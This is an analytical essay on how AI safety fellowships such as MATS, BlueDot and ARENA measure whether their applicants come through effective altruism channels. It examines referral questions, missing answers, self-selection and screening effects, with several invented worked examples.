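When a participant's answer conflicted with the link, the Danish team used the link. It also dropped 515 people, about 6% of all participants, who had given more than one answer and whom it could not assign to a single method. This made the categories tidy, but people with several contacts have the paths that are hardest to classify, and a fellowship that did the same would drop applicants like the imaginary student from its data.

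*Effectiveness of multimodal participant recruitment in SPARK* (Daniels, Law and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar choice in a large American study of autism. When someone joined through a recruiting clinic's own link, the system automatically filled in "clinical site/hospital/university" as the answer to "How did you hear about us?", so nobody can now check what those participants would have said. It did this even for people who had first heard of SPARK from a friend or on television.

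SPARK also automatically recorded the referrer, the page a visitor was on just before reaching its site. This was missing for a quarter of participants. Facebook and Instagram accounted for 48% of the known referrers, or 36% if participants with no known referrer are included in the total.

For fellowships, tracked links would probably give adverts and podcasts too much credit relative to personal recommendations. BlueDot found that about half of its applicants in March 2024 had come on someone's recommendation. A spoken recommendation leaves no link, and the person who receives it is likely to search for the program by name. If a program switched from asking applicants how they heard of it to tracking links, the recorded share from personal contacts and local groups could fall for that reason alone.

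### How a changed form can look like a trend

MATS's education figures show how easily this can happen. They come from *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis from a set dated May 10, 2026. It compares the education of applicants to five cohorts, ending with summer 2026. The last column below gives the total for each row.

| Cohort | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Total |
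|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| 7 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
| 8 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| 9 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

The doctoral share of MATS applicants rose for four cohorts and then fell from 28% to 8%. Between the same two cohorts, applications grew by 70%, from 1,296 to 2,210. Taken literally, these figures mean that the number of doctoral applicants fell from about 360 to about 180.

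But a quarter of the applicants in the last row are missing because, according to the notes to the analysis, the chart leaves out those with no recorded education level. The true doctoral share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the missing applicants belonged in that column, to 33%, if all of them did, which would be higher than in any earlier cohort. Recalculating without them gives about 11%, but that is right only if they resembled the other applicants.

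MATS doesn't explain the gap. In summer 2026 it took applicants' enrollment status from an explicit question, so that part of the form may well have changed. Current doctoral students may have given an answer that the analysis didn't recognize. The same set of analyses records a software fault that would have silently emptied some other fields if MATS hadn't caught it.

The written takeaways don't match the table either. According to them, the share of applicants with bachelor's degrees is growing and the share with doctorates is declining modestly, so MATS is broadening its pool. In the table, the bachelor's share falls from 44% to 35%, and the doctorate share falls only in the incomplete row, where the drop is sudden.

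A referral chart could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a program replaced the option "EA community" with "EA group", "EA conference" and "EA Forum", but its analysis still looked for the old label. The EA share would drop to zero, and readers couldn't tell that this was an error unless the program also published the missing answers. Smaller faults are fairly common. MATS, for example, found that two follow-up panels had been swapped in its questions about earlier involvement in AI safety.

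Moving a question can also change the answers. In a December 2008 Pew survey, 88% of Americans who had just rated President Bush said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. Pew warns that people answering an open question tend to mention things from earlier questions. If a fellowship began asking applicants which AI safety courses they had taken just before asking how they had heard of the program, more of them would probably mention a course. To measure change, Pew advises keeping both the wording and the surrounding questions the same.

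### Which answers count as effective altruist?

The broad count includes 80,000 Hours because it has EA origins. This is reasonable for measuring how much AI safety relies on institutions that the movement built, but not for measuring whether recruits were already effective altruists. In the 2022 EA Survey, 13.5% of respondents had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours, so by definition they had no earlier tie to the movement when they found the organization.

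The pattern also appeared in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, where the figure was 16.5% among people who first became involved that year. The two numbers don't show a fall, because the earlier one covers only that year's newcomers and the later one covers all respondents. The 2022 survey found that 80,000 Hours had become a more common way of first hearing about EA.

The survey covers only people who later became involved in the EA movement. A programmer who used the 80,000 Hours job board, applied to a fellowship and took no further interest in EA would be unlikely to fill it in. The survey therefore shows that 80,000 Hours reaches outsiders, but not what share of the fellowship applicants it refers are outsiders.

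LessWrong is harder to classify. Much of its writing on AI interests people who don't care about charity evaluation. The EA Survey finds that some people first hear about EA there, though this is less common than it used to be, which suggests that a reader can spend time on the site before encountering the movement. But its readers and the movement's members overlap so much that excluding it would hide a real connection. The Long-Term Future Fund's estimate put LessWrong and 80,000 Hours in a single category, so anyone using that estimate can't count one without the other.

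Whether to count "BlueDot" as an EA answer depends more on how its students found it than on its origins in a local EA group. Of the people BlueDot accepted in March 2024, 35% had come from the EA community or 80,000 Hours. If fellowship applicants who answer "BlueDot" found it in similar ways, roughly a third of them would have reached it through a broad EA channel, so counting either all or none of them as EA would be inaccurate. This estimate is rough because people who go on from an introductory course to a fellowship may differ from their classmates.

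One university AI safety group may have split off from an EA group and kept its organizers, while another may have started in a computer science department. The answer "my university's AI safety group" could refer to either kind. A program could ask for the group's name and look it up, but until it does, the answer belongs with AI safety channels and outside the narrow EA count.

Personal contacts are the largest group of answers that are hard to classify. In the 2022 survey, they were the most common way people first heard about EA, at 22.6%. A friend who recommends a fellowship may run the local EA group or may only have seen an advert. The Long-Term Future Fund and BlueDot classified such answers differently. A follow-up question about how the applicant knows the person would settle many cases.

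Leaving all personal contacts out of the EA count could also affect some groups of applicants more than others. In the same survey, 30.2% of women, non-binary people and those who described their gender in their own words had first heard of EA from a personal contact, compared with 18.4% of men. If fellowship applicants are similar, the count would exclude a larger share of the first group's answers than of the men's.

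Referrals from staff at AI companies raise a different problem, because the person and the platform can fall into different categories. The researcher whose post prompted the student to apply might be a committed effective altruist, a fellowship mentor looking for good applicants, or both. Depending on the form, the student's answer could go under social media, personal contacts or AI companies. None of these is explicitly an EA channel, and investigating the private beliefs of everyone who shares a link would be impractical and unfair. The most accurate label is probably "staff at an AI company", with the platform recorded separately.

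The answer "a podcast" is also ambiguous, because it could mean Sam Harris's show, which covers many other subjects, or the one that 80,000 Hours produces. Of the people who became involved in EA in 2020, 15.2% had first heard of it on a podcast, and 59% of those answers referred to Harris.

### From 20% to 85% with the same answers

Suppose 100 applicants each name one source, and EA groups get 20 answers, 80,000 Hours 15, LessWrong 15, BlueDot 15, personal contacts 20 and social media 15. The EA share depends on which of these sources the program counts as EA.

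| Answers counted as EA | EA share |
|---|---|
| EA groups | 20% |
| EA groups and 80,000 Hours | 35% |
| The above and LessWrong | 50% |
| The above and BlueDot | 65% |
| The above and personal contacts | 85% |

The 20% figure is a fair measure of referrals from channels that carry the EA name. The 85% figure is much harder to defend because it counts every friend and colleague as an effective altruist. Reasonable people could choose any of the three figures in between, and a program that wanted to look independent of the movement or close to it could easily find a definition that supported either impression.

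This invented program's referral question has no option for university AI safety groups or staff at AI companies. Applicants who heard about the program through them must have chosen another option, perhaps "personal contacts" or "social media", so the list of options already partly determined how their answers were classified.

The program's reported EA share could fall from 65% one year to 35% the next even if applicants gave identical answers in both years. This could happen if staff decided in the second year to count LessWrong and BlueDot as AI safety organizations instead of EA ones. Readers would see a collapse in EA recruitment when only the classification had changed. The new classification might be better, but to show a trend, the program would have to re-sort the first year's answers by the new rule.

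A fixed definition can mislead too. If 10 people who would have named an EA group in the second year name BlueDot instead, EA groups fall from 20 answers to 10 and BlueDot rises from 15 to 25. The EA share then halves under the narrow definition but stays at 65% under the one that includes BlueDot. To tell whether the program has become less dependent on the movement, we would need to know how those 10 people found BlueDot, which the program's own form wouldn't record.

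The EA share of the people BlueDot accepted in March 2024 could likewise be anywhere from 20% to 55%. The higher figure counts both 80,000 Hours and every recommendation with no stated source as EA.

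## Applicants' earlier ties to effective altruism and AI safety

A program can also ask applicants about their prior ties to effective altruism (EA) and AI safety. Their answers can contradict what the referral source suggests. For example, if an EA group leader sees a fellowship on LinkedIn and a newcomer finds it on the 80,000 Hours job board, only the newcomer could count as an EA recruit by referral source.

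According to the MATS staff page, a research manager named Rich discovered AI safety through 80,000 Hours four months into a physics doctorate. He left the doctorate in early 2018 to become a software engineer, took the AI Safety Fundamentals course in 2024, and later did research at MATS as a scholar. Like Kidd, he could have given a truthful answer by naming only a course when asked how he had heard of MATS.

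Ties to EA and ties to AI safety also need to be counted separately. Some people have both. For example, a member of MATS's operations staff was president of Columbia University's EA group and led discussions for its AI alignment club. But an engineer who has published on AI safety may have no interest in EA, and a committed effective altruist may have spent a decade on malaria without reading a paper about AI. Programs mostly ask about AI safety, which is what they need to know to judge an application, so their data include little about applicants' ties to EA.

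### What MATS recorded in summer 2026

In its summer 2026 application, MATS asked applicants to tick how they had engaged with AI safety, such as through a structured course or a research program, and to write how long they had been involved. MATS wanted to know whether applicants were working on AI safety for the right reasons, and also asked them to rank the risks from AI. Its analysis of the answers mentions no question about effective altruism.

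MATS doesn't give the share of applicants who ticked each box, so outsiders can't tell how many had taken a course. It only counted the boxes ticked by each of 2,203 applicants and tested whether the total predicted which applicants the mentors would rank.

Applicants' total number of earlier ties barely predicted whether they were ranked. If you picked one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the ranked one would have the higher total about 52.5% of the time, counting equal totals as half, compared with 50% by chance. According to MATS, this is because a count can't distinguish one serious commitment from several superficial ones.

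Length of involvement did somewhat better, at about 60%, although MATS's summary describes both measures as close to chance. MATS could use the answers of only 1,235 applicants, or 56%. Applicants answered in free text, and MATS could process answers like "2 years" or "6 months" but dropped those longer than 80 characters. The 968 missing applicants may include both people with nothing to report and people whose history took a paragraph to explain. An average for the rest could therefore be too high or too low, and MATS didn't publish one. Even a usable answer is ambiguous, since a person who read one book in 2019 and did little afterward could write "seven years".

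### The swapped panels

Ticking a box on the form opened a second panel that asked for details, such as which course the applicant had taken. Two of these panels were swapped.

| Boxes the applicant ticked | Panel the form opened | Are the details usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Structured course only | Research programs | No |
| Research program only | Structured courses | No |
| Both | Both | Yes |

The boxes themselves still worked, so MATS could publish the share of applicants who had taken a course. It can't reliably say how many had taken BlueDot's or been through any particular research program. Those details would help most with the question of EA recruitment, because programs differ so much in where their participants come from.

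In its notes, MATS advises anyone using the details to restrict the analysis to people who ticked both boxes. But that group is unusual. Suppose 600 applicants had taken a course and 150 of them had also been in a research program. The 150 would have usable answers, but they would probably be more experienced than the other 450 and have more contacts in the field. Even if most of the 150 had taken BlueDot's course, most of the others might not have.

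### Applicants who had applied before

About 26% of the pool (569 people) had applied to MATS in an earlier round, so their answers to "How did you hear about us?" refer to an older event, possibly as far back as 2022. MATS doesn't know which round they had applied to, because the form only asked them to answer yes or no to whether they had applied before.

Returning applicants made up a much larger share of the people mentors wanted than of all applicants. In MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, they were 86 (46%) of the 188 ranked applicants whose history is known. A referral chart of successful applicants would therefore be more out of date than one of all applicants.

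Suppose 30% of returning applicants had first heard of MATS through EA groups, but only 10% of this year's first-time applicants had. If everyone named their original source, and the source didn't affect their chances of being ranked, EA groups would account for about 15% of all applicants and 19% of ranked ones. Both figures would overstate how much MATS now relied on EA groups to reach new people. A chart of only the 1,633 first-time applicants would avoid this.

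MATS says that returning applicants' advantage over first-timers came mostly from getting through the early stages. In the empirical research track, about 49% of them reached the mentors' review, compared with 31% of first-timers. They also did better at that stage, where mentors ranked 26% of them and 15% of first-timers. MATS suggests that people who hadn't improved since their last attempt may not have reapplied, that those who did reapply may have thought more about AI safety in the meantime, and that some had learned how to fill in the form. It recommends recording each person's earlier round and result, which would help separate these explanations and would also date the referral answers.

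### References from people in the field

References are better evidence of a tie than a ticked box because someone else has to vouch for the applicant. Each applicant could list up to two referees, and MATS used an AI model to sort the referees into eight types. According to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, 250 of the 2,203 applicants, or 11%, had a referee from an AI safety organization. Mentors ranked 19.6% of these applicants, compared with 7.2% of other applicants, making this the strongest signal of ranking among the reference types.

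The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. "Everyone else" includes 412 people with no reference on record, many of whom MATS had screened out before they were due to supply one. Among applicants who had at least one reference, but none from an AI safety organization, 8.9% were ranked. People with a referee in the field were still more than twice as likely to be ranked. Some of this difference could come from the reference itself, which the mentors could read, and some from the research experience that earned it.

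The share of people with a referee in AI safety grows at each stage. Among summer applicants it was 11%, rising to 26% among those whom mentors ranked. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that 32 of 86 fellows (37%) in the previous cohort had such a referee. Looking only at fellows would therefore exaggerate how heavily MATS recruits from people already known in AI safety.

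Mentors in that earlier cohort rated the 32 fellows 7.65 out of 10 on average and the other 54 fellows 7.31. For the 59 fellows who also had scores from MATS's central reviewers, knowing about the reference did not improve predictions based on those scores. The reviewers had rated applicants' motivation to work on AI safety, so they had probably taken the same thing into account.

MATS recorded only the type of employer each referee had, so these data don't measure applicants' involvement in EA. A referee at an AI safety organization may have met the applicant at an EA conference, or may have supervised the applicant's summer project without ever discussing EA.

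### Who published the MATS figures

Neither these MATS analyses nor their overview names an author, though parts of the overview are in the first person. The set is on a different site from MATS's own, but it draws on applicants' records and mentors' private evaluations of fellows, which an outsider would be unlikely to have.

The wording also suggests that an insider wrote the analysis. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares the new selection process with "what we had before". The analysis of references calls the sorting of referees a "Sanyu-side" step, and Sanyu Rajakumar runs the application process, according to his MATS staff page, *Sanyu Rajakumar*. The unsigned analysis almost certainly came from inside MATS, most likely from the program team, which selects fellows and analyzes the program's impact. This evidence doesn't establish that Rajakumar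 or anyone else on the team wrote it.

Another reason for some caution is that the text on references contradicts its own table. According to the text, applicants with government or policy referees did worse than others, but in the table, mentors ranked 12.2% of them and 8.3% of the rest. As with the education figures, the tables are safer to rely on than the summaries.

### AE Studio's two surveys

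AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed the alignment and effective altruism (EA) communities in early 2024. About 125 alignment researchers answered one survey (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*), and about 250 people active in EA answered the other. AE Studio meant the EA survey for people who did not do technical alignment research, although some overlap was unavoidable.

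The survey recruited participants through online posts, including *Survey for alignment researchers* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and *Survey for EAs* on the EA Forum. Each eligible response earned a $40 donation to charity. Everyone who took part had seen a call on a community website or heard of it from someone, and had chosen to spend 10 or 15 minutes on a form. Alignment researchers who never visit such sites had little chance of being included.

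AE Studio surveyed each community separately, which let it compare their personalities and opinions but is a poor way to find out how many people belong to both. Its published results don't include the share of alignment researchers who considered themselves effective altruists, and that share can't be calculated from the two surveys' totals, 125 and 250. The anonymized answers to both surveys are public in the *Alignment survey dashboard* repository, so anyone can check whether another question comes close to measuring it.

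In its EA survey, AE Studio counted people as actively involved if they worked more than five hours a week in an EA cause area, such as global health or animal welfare. Rethink Priorities' EA Survey asks respondents to place themselves on a scale of involvement. Its examples of the highest level include helping to lead an EA group and working at an organization aligned with the movement.

These definitions can classify the same person differently. A nurse at a malaria charity who had never heard of EA could pass the five-hour test, though she would be unlikely to come across the survey. A student who organized an EA group for three hours a week would fail the test but could put himself at the top of Rethink Priorities' scale.

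The choice of sample and question may also have affected the results. AE Studio's respondents generally found AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher at Rethink Priorities objected that this didn't match Rethink Priorities' own data, in which AI risk and biosecurity came out on top among more than 500 people who worked for EA organizations. AE Studio replied that it had asked how promising each cause was, while Rethink Priorities had asked how much priority each should get. AE Studio also aimed its survey at people outside alignment research, which probably lowered the rating for AI.

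Fellowships could compare answers more easily from year to year if they asked applicants whether they had attended an EA conference, belonged to an EA group or worked for an EA organization, instead of asking a general question about involvement.

### Coefficient Giving's survey of influences

The funder Coefficient Giving came closer to measuring EA's influence on people's careers. In 2020 and 2023 it surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and safety organizations. It asked them to list, without prompting, the four things that had most influenced their current path. A grantmaker on the team that ran the surveys published some of the 2023 results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

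Of 329 respondents, 25% listed a university group, 20% listed 80,000 Hours, 12% listed the main EA conferences and 11% listed Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Fewer listed LessWrong (4%), the EA Forum (3%), MATS (about 2%) or the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course (about 2%). The answers mostly describe people's experiences between 2020 and 2022, when MATS and the course were still new.

An influence is different from both a referral source and a tie. Someone could have spent years in an EA group and still list a partner, a supervisor and two books as their influences. The 12% who named an EA conference certainly had contact with the movement, but the other 88% may have had just as much.

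The sample also leans toward people whom such programs had reached, because Coefficient Giving found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do this kind of outreach. Coefficient Giving also funded many of the programs, and respondents knew who was asking, which may have brought those programs to mind. It warned readers about all of this and against treating the results as current.

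This person, who talks to a lot of people in the field, also has the impression that many more people came to AI safety through EA before 2023, and that it is now more common to encounter AI safety directly. The 2023 survey can't test this, because nearly everything it captured happened before the supposed change.

Searches found no survey from 2025 or 2026 that reports how many AI safety workers or fellows are involved in EA. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (February 2026) has answers from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk, but its published questions are about how likely catastrophe is, when human-level AI will arrive and where resources should go.

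A question about EA would have been hard to interpret at the summit anyway, because a high EA share would have partly reflected who was invited. One commenter said the Centre for Effective Altruism ran the summit. Another complained that the guests were "heavily selected for belief alignment" with a cluster of views that included EA's, and an organizer accepted this as fair for an event focused on existential risk.

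### University groups and courses

University groups were the most common influence in Coefficient Giving's survey. This influence is also the hardest to interpret, because the published table doesn't separate EA groups from AI safety groups.

The total for EA depends heavily on how many of the university groups respondents listed were EA groups. Without university groups, the conferences, the EA Forum and the Centre for Effective Altruism received 55 mentions. Respondents could list more than one of these, so the mentions came from between 38 and 55 people, or 12% to 17% of respondents. If all 82 people who listed a university group meant an EA group, the range would rise to between 25% and 42%.

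The grantmaker's interviews with people in the field include both kinds. Catherine Brewer, now at Coefficient Giving, went to events at Oxford's EA group, made friends there who were interested in AI safety, and applied to ERA's fellowship because someone in the group told her to. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety team, met the researcher Buck Shlegeris at its retreat, and applied to MATS. He doesn't mention EA in his published account.

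An AI safety group's name alone doesn't show whether a member has ties to effective altruism (EA). Gabriel Wu, who later directed Harvard's group, started college before the university had a formal AI safety team. Somebody gave him a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk by Toby Ord, one of the founders of the EA movement, and he joined a handful of students who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss the subject. A member who arrived a few years later could have attended the AI safety group every week without learning this history. It would be reasonable to record that member's tie to AI safety and leave the EA question blank until somebody asks them.

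No fellowship appears to have published the share of its applicants who belonged to a university effective altruism or AI safety group. MATS's "structured course" box might cover university classes as well as online ones, but MATS has not published the total for that box, and the swapped panels made most of the details unusable.

The closest available figure on applicants' earlier ties is about their referees. Among applicants to MATS for summer 2026, 772 (35%) had a referee who was an academic in AI or machine learning, about three times as many as had one from an AI safety organization. Many of them had presumably taken that academic's class or worked in their lab. But the academic may never have mentioned AI safety, or may just as easily have been the first person to suggest MATS.

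## How advertising, self-selection and screening shape the figures

A referral chart includes only people who heard of the program, applied and answered the question about how they heard of it. A chart of fellows is limited further to those who got a place. People with ties to effective altruism (EA) may be more likely than others to get through some of these steps, so a program's EA share can rise or fall because the program advertised somewhere else or changed a selection test.

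### Where programs advertise

ARENA advertised its September 2025 bootcamp in "relatively narrow channels", including the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety Slack workspaces and its own mailing list, to reach mainly people who already knew something about AI safety. It hasn't published how its roughly 280 applicants heard of the bootcamp, but many presumably did so through these channels. If a third had named 80,000 Hours, we would learn that the job board works, but not how many programmers with no EA connection would have applied if ARENA had advertised to them.

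ARENA described its channels in nearly the same words after its next two rounds, while the number of applications doubled.

| ARENA round | Applications | People selected | Participants already working in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | about 350 | 33 | 8 of 28 |
| September–October 2025 | about 280 | 31 | 1 of 27 |
| January–February 2026 | about 370 | 34 | 3 of 29 |
| May–June 2026 | 571 | 35 | 8 of 26 |

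A growing applicant pool is weak evidence that a program has found new places to recruit, because more people may have been reading the same job board or mailing list. ARENA calls its mailing list "ever-expanding", though everyone on it must have found ARENA some other way first.

The last column rises and falls although the channels stayed the same. Some of this is chance, since the cohorts are small, and some comes from the labels. In the latest round ARENA counted people who had just finished another fellowship, while in spring 2025 ARENA counted "AI alignment researchers". (The number of applications for that spring round is also uncertain, because ARENA later gave it as about 330.)

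Paid adverts let a program choose its audience more precisely. For its June 2024 course, BlueDot Impact aimed most of its adverts at people working in software and machine learning. It stopped advertising to university students, who were cheaper to reach but tended to miss more sessions and submit weaker projects. This change alone could have reduced the number of people shown as coming from universities in a referral chart for that round.

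One of the six audiences BlueDot set up for its LinkedIn adverts was people who had already interacted with it there. Someone in that audience who answered "LinkedIn advert" would have been naming at least their second contact with BlueDot. People who already worked on AI safety also told BlueDot that they had seen its adverts on Twitter and Reddit, so an applicant who came through an advert was not necessarily new to the field.

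BlueDot sometimes divided the credit for an applicant. If someone arrived through a LinkedIn advert but said they had first heard of the course from a friend, BlueDot credited LinkedIn with 0.7 of an applicant. This is more realistic than picking one source, but the 0.7 is a judgment, and a program that used 0.3 would report that its adverts were much less successful, based on the same data.

Reaching outsiders can also be expensive. Amplify, which runs marketing campaigns for EA and AI safety programs, advertised the second round of MARS, a selective research fellowship at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. The campaign brought in one successful applicant from outside the Hub's existing network, at a cost of about $1,700. Posting in a Slack workspace is free, so a program with little money will tend to recruit from communities it already knows, even if it has no preference for them.

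### Who decides to apply

Self-selection, or people deciding for themselves whether to apply, favors those who already care about the subject. The organizers of AI Safety Camp, which puts participants into small research teams for a few weeks, commissioned an assessment from Arb Research. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), Holton and Yagudin warned that the camp "draws from people already interested in AIS" (AI safety). Participants who became researchers afterward might therefore have done so without the camp.

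Arb offered this as a caveat and had not measured it, but the answers to its survey were consistent with it. Of 24 past participants who replied, eight said the camp had nudged them toward safety research when they were already heading that way, and four said it had been pivotal. The assessment was not fully independent, since two of Arb's directors had attended the camp and could comment on a draft.

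One commenter on the assessment recalled that the camp accepted about 80% of its applicants in 2018, and attributed this to heavy self-selection among serious people at the time. If that memory is right, the camp's referral figures would have been almost the same for applicants and participants, because nearly all of the filtering would have happened before anyone applied.

*Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, an EA Forum post by the organizers of one fellowship, includes a calculator that helps explain why people who care about AI safety are more willing to apply. The organizers worried that the low acceptance rate was putting off promising candidates. Their calculator multiplies the chance of getting a place by what the place is worth to the applicant, which is the stipend plus anything else they value about the fellowship, minus what they would otherwise earn. It then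 adds £10 for what they learn by applying and subtracts the value of their time.

One of the examples is an early-career professional with a 10% chance of acceptance. She would give up £16,000 in pay for a £7,500 stipend, and she spends three hours on the application at £60 an hour. The result depends on how much she values the rest of the fellowship:

| Value of the fellowship beyond the stipend | Average gain from applying |
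|---|---|
| £0 | −£1,020 |
| £10,000 (the organizers' figure) | −£20 |
| £20,000 | +£980 |

The organizers suggest that contributing to AI safety might be worth tens of thousands of pounds to someone who considers it the world's most pressing problem. So of two equally able engineers, only the one who already holds that view should apply. If she got it from an EA group, the group has affected the applicant pool even if she names a job board on the form.

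The organizers also told readers that their chances might be better than 3.5%, "especially if you're reading this", which was probably true. But they posted this on the EA Forum, so their encouragement to hesitant applicants mostly reached people in a narrow EA channel.

The reader whose discouragement had prompted the post replied that the calculation was too optimistic. People looking for work may already be sending as many applications as they have energy for, so each one means one fewer sent elsewhere. Someone who cares only about AI safety has fewer alternatives to weigh against each application.

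### Long applications

*My MATS 11.0 application experience*, written by an applicant who got a place for autumn 2026, estimates that the process took 35 to 40 hours. The first form took only two hours. The applicant had about a week to answer 14 essay questions for nine streams, which took more than half of the total time.

The applicant spent much of that time thinking up research proposals, and expected the essays to take less time for people who knew more about AI safety. Someone who had spent a year discussing such ideas in a reading group might have several proposals ready, while an engineer with a full-time job and no contacts in the field would have to start from nothing that week.

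The length of the later application stages could affect a chart of people who finished applying, but not one based on the first form, unless people hear about the essays and never start. Programs could show whether it does by publishing how many applicants from each source gave up.

The OpenAI safety team's stream accepted this applicant, whose resume showed no machine learning or AI safety experience. This supports MATS's claim that it welcomes people whom "traditional pipelines may overlook". But the applicant was already interested in AI safety, had read a little about it, and chose MATS partly for its reputation in the AI safety community. Applicants without experience can still have ties to that community, which may affect how they hear of fellowships.

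Alumni surveys also suggest that many fellows were committed before they arrived. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. ML Safety Scholars, a 2022 summer program that taught machine learning, reported that 90% of its students had already had some contact with EA or AI safety, but it didn't count the two separately.

Self-selection distorts a referral chart when some audiences are more likely to apply than others. Suppose 1,000 people see an advert on LinkedIn and 1% apply, while 100 people hear of the program at a university AI safety group and 20% apply. The chart would show 10 applicants from LinkedIn and 20 from the group, although the advert reached ten times as many people.

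### Screening and views about AI risk

After people apply, the program's screening can change the mix again. In its summer 2026 application, MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI. MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking, and later checked whether the score predicted which applicants mentors would rank for a place.

| Applicants by score | Number | Average score | Ranked by a mentor stream |
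|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants in the highest fifth were four times as likely as those in the lowest to appear on a mentor's list, and they made up about a third of everyone ranked.

MATS says that most of the difference in scores between ranked and unranked applicants arose before the mentors' review, because people with low scores were less likely to reach it. Its figures only partly support this. A random ranked applicant would outscore a random unranked one about 65% of the time in the whole pool, and still 61% of the time among people in the empirical research track who had reached the mentors' review.

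The score could change the mix of backgrounds because people's views on AI risk depend partly on where they learned about it. MATS doesn't give the reference ranking in its analysis, but someone who reads LessWrong or has taken BlueDot's course is probably more likely to match it than a statistician who has mostly thought about biased algorithms. If so, LessWrong and BlueDot would account for a larger share of ranked applicants than of all applicants.

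The effect would probably be moderate. Suppose half of the applicants from one channel scored in the highest fifth and half in the middle fifth, while those from another channel were split between the middle and lowest fifths. Even with this very large difference in views, mentors would rank about 12% of the first group and 6% of the second if only the score mattered.

A high score, like references from AI safety organizations, is a sign of familiarity with the field. None of this shows that MATS prefers members of the EA movement, since a security engineer who has never heard of EA could match the reference ranking exactly.

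It is also unclear whether the score itself helped anyone. In the empirical track, MATS chose applicants for the mentors' review using a formula that combined research skills, technical ability and soft skills but left out the risk ranking. High scorers may have done better because they had more relevant research experience or wrote more convincing essays.

MATS recommends keeping the question as an effective screen that takes little effort, but not trusting it blindly. Chris Ackerman had argued in an internal memo that MATS should filter harder for commitment to AI safety. If it did, the share of fellows from AI safety and EA channels could rise even if the mix of applicants stayed the same.

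### Other ways that screening changes the mix

In spring 2025, ARENA had more doctoral researchers and fewer software engineers than in its previous round. It hadn't planned this change, and thought the weight it gave to engagement with technical AI safety might have caused it. A similar criterion could favor some referral sources over others, though ARENA has published nothing that would test this.

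Applicants' choice of research area also affects the figures. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 687 people chose the theory track and mentors ranked 75 of them, or 11%. Of the 277 who chose compute infrastructure, mentors ranked 14, or 5%. People could choose several tracks, so the groups overlap. If LessWrong readers tend to prefer theory, they might make up a larger share of ranked applicants than of all applicants, even if mentors ignored how applicants had heard of the program.

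### The same trend among applicants and fellows

The following invented program accepts 10% of applicants from EA channels and 2% of everyone else. It grows quickly between the two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 400 | 1,600 |
| Applicants from EA channels | 240 | 480 |
| EA share of applicants | 60% | 30% |
| Fellows from EA channels | 24 | 48 |
| Other fellows | about 3 | about 22 |
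| EA share of fellows | 88% | 68% |

The number of applicants from EA channels doubles, but their share of the applicant pool halves. The EA share falls much less among fellows, so someone who looked only at the fellows might reasonably conclude that the program still relied heavily on EA.

In Year 1 there are 1.5 EA applicants for every non-EA applicant. Because the program accepts EA applicants at five times the rate of others, there are 7.5 EA fellows for every non-EA fellow. In Year 2 the ratio falls to about 0.43 among applicants and about 2.1 among fellows. The difference in acceptance rates keeps the EA group in the majority among fellows long after it has become a minority of applicants.

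Suppose that in Year 2 the program drops whatever criterion favored EA applicants and accepts 4.4% of each group. It still has about 70 fellows, but the share from EA channels falls from 88% to 30%. More than half of that fall comes from the change in screening.

A fivefold difference in acceptance rates is probably too high for EA applicants as a whole. BlueDot's March 2024 rates differed by about that much between LessWrong and LinkedIn adverts, but those were its highest and lowest rates, and each source's share of ERA's acceptances was roughly the same as its share of applications. If EA applicants were instead 1.5 times as likely as others to be accepted, the EA share of fellows in the example would fall from 69% to 39%, which is closer to the change among applicants.

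### People who don't answer

A referral question also misses everyone who leaves it blank. Suppose 60% of applicants answer and half of those, or 30% of all applicants, name an EA channel. Anywhere from none to all of the other 40% may have come through EA channels, so the true share is between 30% and 70%.

The width of this range always equals the share of people who didn't answer. With a 95% response rate, the same result would give a range of about 48% to 53%.

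The extremes are unlikely. If between a quarter and three-quarters of the people who didn't answer had come through EA channels, the true share would be between 40% and 60%. That range is still too wide for a program to detect most year-to-year changes. If the EA share among those who answered fell from 50% to 40% the next year, the drop might be real, or different people might have skipped the question. A program could be more confident that the drop was real if the response rate and the kinds of people who answered had stayed the same.

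The same reasoning applies to BlueDot Impact's LinkedIn survey. BlueDot reported that adverts accounted for at least 32%, but if we count everyone who didn't reply or couldn't remember as unknown, the share of the people it asked could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

Holton and Yagudin handled missing answers more carefully. Only about 10% of AI Safety Camp's past participants replied to their survey, and 17% of those said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the others, the figure for all participants would be 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin then looked up the careers of 101 participants from three camps, whether or not they had replied, and found eight who had plausibly changed direction afterward. They settled on an estimate of 5–10%.

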